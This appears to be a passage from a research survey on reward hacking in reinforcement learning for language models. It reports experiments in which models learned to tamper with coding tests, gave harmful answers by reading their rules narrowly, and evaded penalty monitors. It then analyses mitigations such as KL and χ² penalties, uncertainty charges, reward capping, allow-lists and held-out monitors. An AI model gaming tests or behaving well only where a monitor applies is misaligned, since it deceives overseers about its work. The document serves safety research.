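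The researchers repeated the training with models that had first learned a written constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. These models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the requests in the rewarded style after 60 steps, and roughly matched the original model after 120. When training continued to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the models gave harmful answers to 65 per cent of these requests after 120 steps. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so that rule in particular didn't cause the delay.

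Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. They could still state the rules but interpreted them narrowly enough to permit the rewarded behaviour.

A second experiment rewarded hacking in agentic coding environments. The original model's hacking rate on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models with a constitution learned to hack too. Adding conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, made no difference on the coding tasks, even though they made up about a quarter of each training step. But the models with a constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model on single-turn writing tasks, which were unlike the coding environments and where the new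 reward didn't directly encourage hacking.

These results come from one 20-billion-parameter model. Khursheed and colleagues call their set-up deliberately artificial and suggest that agentic constitution training, or more of it, might have worked better.

Opposing rewards don't always win. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a known loophole, in a set-up based on earlier work by Wong and colleagues. All the coding rewards applied under a system prompt that cast the model as a programmer. In one version, the researchers also added a KL penalty that applied only under the default prompt, where there was no coding reward. The table compares it with an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight:

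| Training | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it | Accuracy, programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Reward only | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

The last row shows that the model also held back from hacking in a context where hacking would have earned full reward. Like any KL penalty, this one did not require a way to detect hacking. With the penalty, the model still kept most of the accuracy it gained from training under the programmer prompt.

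Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made hacking so rare that training had few chances to reinforce it. Their model started with a hacking rate of zero, whereas gpt-oss-20b already complied with 8 per cent of the harmful requests in the rewarded style, so training had examples to reinforce from the start. This difference could explain why restraint spread in one experiment and not in the other, but nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also differ in model, penalised behaviour and kind of penalty.

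### What could explain the difference

Varied training data seems to help, as Anthropic found when it broadened its safety prompts. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because training on health conversations alone improved behaviour on coding tasks, and the goblins came from a single personality. Earlier training also matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave.

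Another possibility is that training transfers further when it teaches reasons or general traits. This would fit the results from both the advice conversations and the trait rewards, and it resembles Armstrong's hope that a robot could infer a general rule from a list of patches. However, Khursheed and colleagues found that a constitution that explained its rules had little benefit over one that only stated them. A penalty for a single offence may transfer less than a reward for honesty, but none of these experiments compares the two directly.

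The case for competing rewards is stronger, because Khursheed and colleagues found that, in the same models, restraint mostly failed on tasks that rewarded the offence and partly survived on tasks that didn't. In one exception, a preference for American companies that the constitution had taught often faded even during later training that didn't oppose it.

Whether a trained behaviour spreads to other contexts may also depend on how differently the model represents those contexts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviours, including goblin mentions and reward hacking, under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviour tended to be more specific to its training prompt when that prompt produced internal states further from those under the default prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained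 to hack under the ordinary prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and it hacked on 69.0 per cent of tasks under that prompt and 69.5 per cent under the others.

By this measure, mentions of goblins should have stayed fairly close to the Nerdy prompt, because that prompt is so distinctive. Earlier training may explain why they spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins first under the default prompt and then under other prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. ChatGPT had also been through earlier training, but it is conjecture that this caused the spread.

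These results suggest that if a policy can easily tell when a penalty applies, it could learn to avoid the penalised behaviour only in those cases. If the monitor runs only when the test file is editable, the assistant can use the file's permissions to tell when tampering is penalised. It has no such cue if the penalised tasks look like all the others. This too is conjecture, because the 120 models learned to produce a behaviour, not to avoid one.

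The wording of a prompt can matter in a similar way. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether models trained to admit factual errors would also admit to hidden objectives. There was less transfer when the training prompt explicitly told the models to admit errors, while a prompt that gave them a generally honest character increased transfer on two of four tasks. Perhaps an explicit instruction already produces the behaviour, so training does less to change how the model acts without that instruction.

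Behaviour can spread to other prompts even when training is designed to confine it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to limit misaligned behaviour to prompts containing an invented token. After training, English synonyms for the token often triggered the behaviour too, as did prompts that negated the original instruction, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

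## Ways to keep a policy inside the scope, or to widen it

A policy that learns restraint inside a penalty's scope may not show it outside, so designers have reason to keep the policy inside that scope or to widen it. Most language-model training already includes one such measure, the KL penalty.

### Staying close to the reference policy

The KL penalty limits drift because a policy can make a rare response common only by moving far from the reference policy. This helps if the responses that the reward model badly overrates are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out how rare by treating the learned reward as the true value plus an error and asking how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. The error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t), and heavy-tailed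 if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/t³.

Suppose a policy raises the share of its responses with an error above t to 10/t. Its average reward then rises by about 10 points or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence this requires depends on the tail:

| t | Share of responses above t | KL if the probability was 1/t³ | KL if the probability was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
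| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. A policy can get the same gain with less divergence by giving more extreme responses less often. Nearly all its other responses stay the same, so their true value hardly changes. With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence allows only a small gain.

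The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together if β is fixed. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target, because the policy could then keep raising its reward by making its hacks more extreme.

They also tested two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random text. They then searched for the text that this model would score highest. If a policy used the best text they found for 1 per cent of its responses, its divergence would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

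Light-tailed error is not enough to guarantee that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes, however. The proof also assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is noisy for responses with a true value between −1 and 1, and exact for all others. The reward is correct on average at every true value. But the highest rewards go to responses in the noisy range that have large errors, so selecting more strictly for reward can't push the average true value above 1.

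A penalty λC with C between 0 and 1 is never wrong by more than λ, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. The KL penalty can still fail without heavy-tailed errors, as in the earlier example, where an unflagged offence earned 2 extra points and β fell below about 0.29.

### Comparing the situations a policy visits

Small changes in each choice can lead an agent that acts over many steps into very different situations. Suppose the coding assistant can permanently switch off a check at any step. The reference policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so at each step, and the trained policy has a 1 per cent chance. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.014 for each choice. But after 100 steps, the trained policy has switched off the check in 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 10 per cent for the reference policy.

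*Correlated Proxies* describes the same problem in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The learned policy's doses stayed close to the reference policy's and were usually slightly lower, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

The paper therefore compares occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. Training maximises

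J(π) − λ_χ·√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref),

where J is the average learned reward and μ is the occupancy measure. The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1 over what the trained policy does. It grows with the ratio itself, while KL grows with the ratio's logarithm. If training raises a response from 0.1 to 76.8 per cent, as in the earlier example, that response contributes about 5 to the KL divergence and 590 to χ².

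The theory also gives the weight, λ_χ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both measured on the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that a weaker correlation keeps the policy closer to the reference. With this weight, any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on the objective also earns more true reward, provided that it does only things the reference policy sometimes does.

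In the example with good responses, flagged offences and unflagged offences, r is about 0.985 and the formula gives a weight of about 0.16. The best policy then never commits the flagged offence and commits the unflagged one in only 0.6 per cent of responses. But the designers have to estimate r from labelled responses, and a sample of 500 from the reference policy would contain no unflagged offences about 60 per cent of the time. The learned and true rewards would then agree on the whole sample, so the designers would estimate r as 1 and set the weight to 0, leaving no protection against an offence they hadn't yet seen.

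This table gives the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Learned or proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
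| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Each penalty uses the weight that gave the highest true reward, which designers normally can't measure. In glucose control, even the best KL penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy.

For a chat model that gives one response, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters. The score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with χ² and to 16.81 with KL, as measured by a larger reward model used in place of the true reward. The KL result varied by 0.27 between runs, so this difference could be chance. The advantage of occupancy measures should appear in agents that work over many turns. *Correlated Proxies* estimates these measures by training a discriminator to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, which adds another learned model that may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

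### Charging for uncertainty

Distance from the reference policy is only a rough guide to where a reward model is wrong. Another approach subtracts a charge wherever the reward model is unsure:

r*(x, y) = r(x, y) − κu(x, y),

where u is the estimated uncertainty and κ its weight. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, have the reward model output a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. A response is uncertain if its range of plausible scores overlaps heavily with those of other recent responses. For two responses with the same standard deviation s and means d apart, the overlap is exp(−d²/8s²). With s = 1, it is 0.61 when the means are 2 apart and 0.01 when they are 6 apart. With s = 3, a difference of 6 gives 0.61 again.

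They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and had another model compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The best win rate was 54.7 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for a standard reward model and 50.3 per cent for the best of three methods that combined five reward models. Performance peaked after 960 steps instead of 640, so the penalty delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With κ = 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

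The formula also has a weakness that might benefit an overrated behaviour. Suppose most responses have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new kind of response has a mean of 10. If its standard deviation is also 1, the overlap is about 0.000004 and the penalty almost disappears. If its standard deviation is 5, the overlap is 0.24. The method therefore depends on the standard deviation rising with the score.

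InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. It is trained to keep information that predicts which response people prefer and discard the rest, which is meant to remove misleading cues such as length. When GPT-4 labelled responses from trained policies as hacked or normal, the hacked ones tended to lie far from the reference policy's responses in this compressed space.

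Reinforcement learning then subtracts a charge proportional to that distance. The distance allows for how much the reference policy's responses normally vary in each direction, so a gap of 5 counts for more where the standard deviation is 1 than where it is 10. The table compares policies based on Qwen2.5-7B with one trained on a standard reward model and a KL penalty, as GPT-4 judged them. The remaining comparisons were ties:

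| Training | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no distance charge | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |
| InfoRM with distance charge | 64.8% / 11.3% | 33.9% / 27.1% |

InfoRM alone did worse than the standard method on harmlessness prompts, which suggests that filtering the reward model's input doesn't replace a limit on drift. The distance penalty does limit drift, although it allows changes in wording that a KL penalty would penalize. It would miss an offending response that resembles the reference policy's usual responses in the compressed space.

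### The regress objection

An uncertainty estimate also comes from a learned model, so a policy trained on r − κu gains from responses where u is wrongly low, just as it does from responses where r is wrongly high. Adding an estimate of how reliable u is would have the same problem, because that estimate would also be learned.

The best reply is that u only has to be high for unfamiliar responses, whether they are a new kind of tampering or a new kind of honest repair. This is easier than the monitor's task of telling the two apart. A policy that avoids unfamiliar responses can still earn reward from familiar honest ones, so the main drawback is lost improvement.

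There is some evidence that an estimate can do this. The uncertainty that Sun and colleagues measured was lower on ordinary chat than on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. But another estimate, the disagreement among five separate reward models, was about the same on all of them. These were also easy cases, because Japanese text is obviously different from English chat, whereas a new way of tampering with tests may look like ordinary Python. And no policy had been trained to lower the uncertainty on these texts. The probes of Wong and colleagues lost accuracy under that kind of training, and an uncertainty estimate might too.

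The reply also covers only errors that come from unfamiliarity. If the labels mark failed attempts at tampering as innocent, a monitor trained on thousands of such examples can be confidently wrong about them, and more familiarity would lower u. A gate causes a separate problem, because the penalty has no effect where the gate is closed.

### Limiting the gain

Designers can also reduce what a policy could earn from an error they haven't found. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

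σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is its score for a reference response to the same prompt. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the policy is about as good as the reference, and levels off as the policy pulls ahead.

Suppose the reward model scores an uncovered offence 10 points above the reference response, and an honest response 1 point above it. The offence leads by 9 points on the original scale. After the transformation, the two earn 0.99995 and 0.731, so the lead is only 0.27. If the reference policy gives the honest response 900 times as often, the offence overtakes it when β is below this lead divided by 6.8:

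| Honest response's score above the reference | Offence's lead, before and after | β at which the offence takes over, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 0.27 | 1.3 and 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 and 0.018 | 0.9 and 0.003 |

The cap makes a weak KL penalty much more effective, especially once honest responses are good. Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, which would be enough in the second row but not in the first. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so the optimal policy still commits the offence if β is small enough.

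In their main test, they trained Gemma2-2B with reinforcement learning and compared it with the model before that training, correcting for answer length. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on unmodified scores won 0.1 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained on transformed scores won 70.8 per cent. Averaging the weights of several reward models gave a win rate of 60.7 per cent. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running average gave 0 per cent, perhaps because that limit rises with the policy's average score.

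These large differences come partly from comparing policies at the end of training. Fu and colleagues report that the transformation did little for the best checkpoint, and that the benefit was less clear for Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse without it. The transformation also helped less with GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic, a model that predicts future reward and can be destabilised by large rewards. GRPO's rescaling may also contribute. If one offence is grouped with fifteen honest responses that score equally, its advantage is about 3.9 whether it outscores them by 9 points or by 0.27.

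Capping the task reward also makes a penalty easier to set. If the reward can't exceed 1 and honest work earns at least 0, any λ above 1 makes a fully detected offence worse than honest work. But capping can hide differences that matter. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the limit.

### Retraining the penalty on what the policy does now

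All these methods leave the penalty's scope as it is. To widen it, designers can sample responses from the current policy, label them, retrain the monitor and continue training the policy. This improves coverage because the labelled responses come from the distribution the policy has reached.

The timing of retraining matters because reward can make an offence spread quickly. Suppose a new kind of tampering starts at 0.1 per cent of responses and doubles every ten steps. At the start, designers who sampled 1,000 responses would expect only one example, and might not recognise it. After 50 steps, a sample of the same size would contain about 32 examples, probably enough to retrain on. After 90 steps, the tampering would appear in about half of all responses.

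The retraining data also needs to include the old examples. Once the policy stops committing an offence, new samples no longer include it, and a monitor retrained only on those samples could lose the ability to detect it. The policy could then return to the offence. Even with all the examples, retraining can't correct a mistake that the annotators keep making, and it begins only after the policy has committed the offence.

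### Setting the weight by a constraint

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine a new penalty with a method that chooses its weight automatically. They start from a model that has already learned to hack. They compare its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, and train a new reward model that explains the change in behaviour. They then split the reward model's score into contributions from many features, and use known examples of hacking to find the features whose contributions are unusually large in those cases. This divides the total score into a clean part and a hacking part, H.

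One of their methods maximises the clean part while keeping the average of H below a limit ε. After each update, the weight changes to

λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[H] − ε)).

With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for instance, a measured average of 0.5 raises λ by 0.2. Another method subtracts H with a fixed weight. The table shows results from two settings. The gap is the difference between the score the policy trained on and a stronger reward model's score, and the other columns concern a policy that had become too cautious:

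| Method | Gap | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clipped reward | 1.48 | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| InfoRM | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Fixed weight on H | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Weight set by the constraint | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The constraint did about as well as the fixed weight, so its main advantage is that designers don't have to tune λ. They still have to choose ε, which Beigi and colleagues typically set at 10 to 20 per cent of the original average of H. Most of the improvement over the other methods came from knowing what to penalise. This required about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so the method can't target a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed. Beigi and colleagues describe the constraint as a guarantee that hacking stays below ε once training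 settles, but it limits only the measured H. Like *Safe RLHF*, it doesn't constrain a policy that moves to an unmeasured offence.

### Closing the loophole, and approving instead of forbidding

Sometimes designers can remove the reward for an offence without detecting it. For example, they can run the tests from a copy that the coding assistant can't change, so editing the original no longer produces a pass. Tampering then earns the same reward as a failed attempt, and the policy gains nothing by hiding the tampering from a monitor.

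In Wu and Tang's experiments, models trained without the loophole later hacked much less than models trained with the loophole and a penalty. But nothing rewarded hacking at that point, so the result doesn't show how the models would behave if training resumed with the loophole open. Protecting the test file also leaves other shortcuts available, such as printing the expected answers.

A more general version is an allow-list, which rewards only behaviour that a check approves. Unrecognised behaviour then earns nothing, whereas under a penalty it keeps its full reward. In the earlier example at β = 0.25, the penalty left 76.8 per cent of responses as unflagged offences. Suppose instead that a check approves four fifths of the good responses and nothing else, and that each approved response earns 1. The two kinds of offence together would then make up 0.25 per cent of responses. However, the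 good responses that the check fails to recognise would also fall, from 18 to 0.45 per cent.

If the check approves the rare offence and it earns 3 points, the offence rises to 80 per cent of responses, slightly worse than with the penalty. An allow-list therefore helps only if the check rejects unfamiliar responses. A learned classifier may not, since it can give them high scores. An exact rule, such as one that lets the assistant edit only the files named in the task, is more reliable. The boundary in the hide-and-seek game was a rule of this kind. But an assistant could still write a dishonest repair in a permitted file.

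The choice depends on whether it is worse to reject honest solutions or to miss shortcuts. For a narrow task with a few standard solutions, losing some unusual honest ones may be acceptable. For open-ended programming, an allow-list strict enough to exclude every shortcut would probably also exclude much of the useful work.

### Keeping one monitor out of the reward

A designer who uses every available monitor as a penalty has no independent way to tell whether the policy has stopped committing offences or the monitors have stopped detecting them. The designer can instead keep one monitor out of the reward and use it only to check samples from the policy. Training doesn't select responses for low scores on that monitor, so it may still detect offences that the penalty misses. The HACKTRACE monitor detected such offences when the policy evaded a penalty based on words.

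Such a check finds common offences more easily than rare ones. Suppose a held-out monitor catches 70 per cent of offences and wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest responses. In 1,000 responses from an honest policy, it would flag about 30, give or take 5. If 5 per cent of responses were offences, it would flag about 64, a clear difference. If 0.5 per cent were offences, it would flag about 33, which the designers couldn't distinguish from chance unless they took many more samples or had someone read the flagged responses.

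A held-out monitor also needs to rely on evidence that the penalty does not use. The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared became less accurate together, although only one of them supplied the penalty. For example, Miao and colleagues use InfoRM's compressed space to measure how much a policy is hacking, by counting the responses that lie unusually far from the reference policy's. Once training also penalises that distance, a low count may mean only that the policy has learned to avoid the penalty. Similarly, *SAVeR²* grades a model's written reasoning as part of its reward, so a clean chain of reasoning after training is weaker evidence of good behaviour than if the reasoning had not been graded.

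Designers can also select for policies that pass a held-out monitor without adding it to the reward, by discarding each policy that fails and training another. Suppose a policy that evades the penalty has a 10 per cent chance of also passing the monitor. The chance that at least one of ten such policies passes is about 65 per cent. The monitor remains informative about the first policy tested, but becomes less so each time designers use its result to decide which policy to keep.
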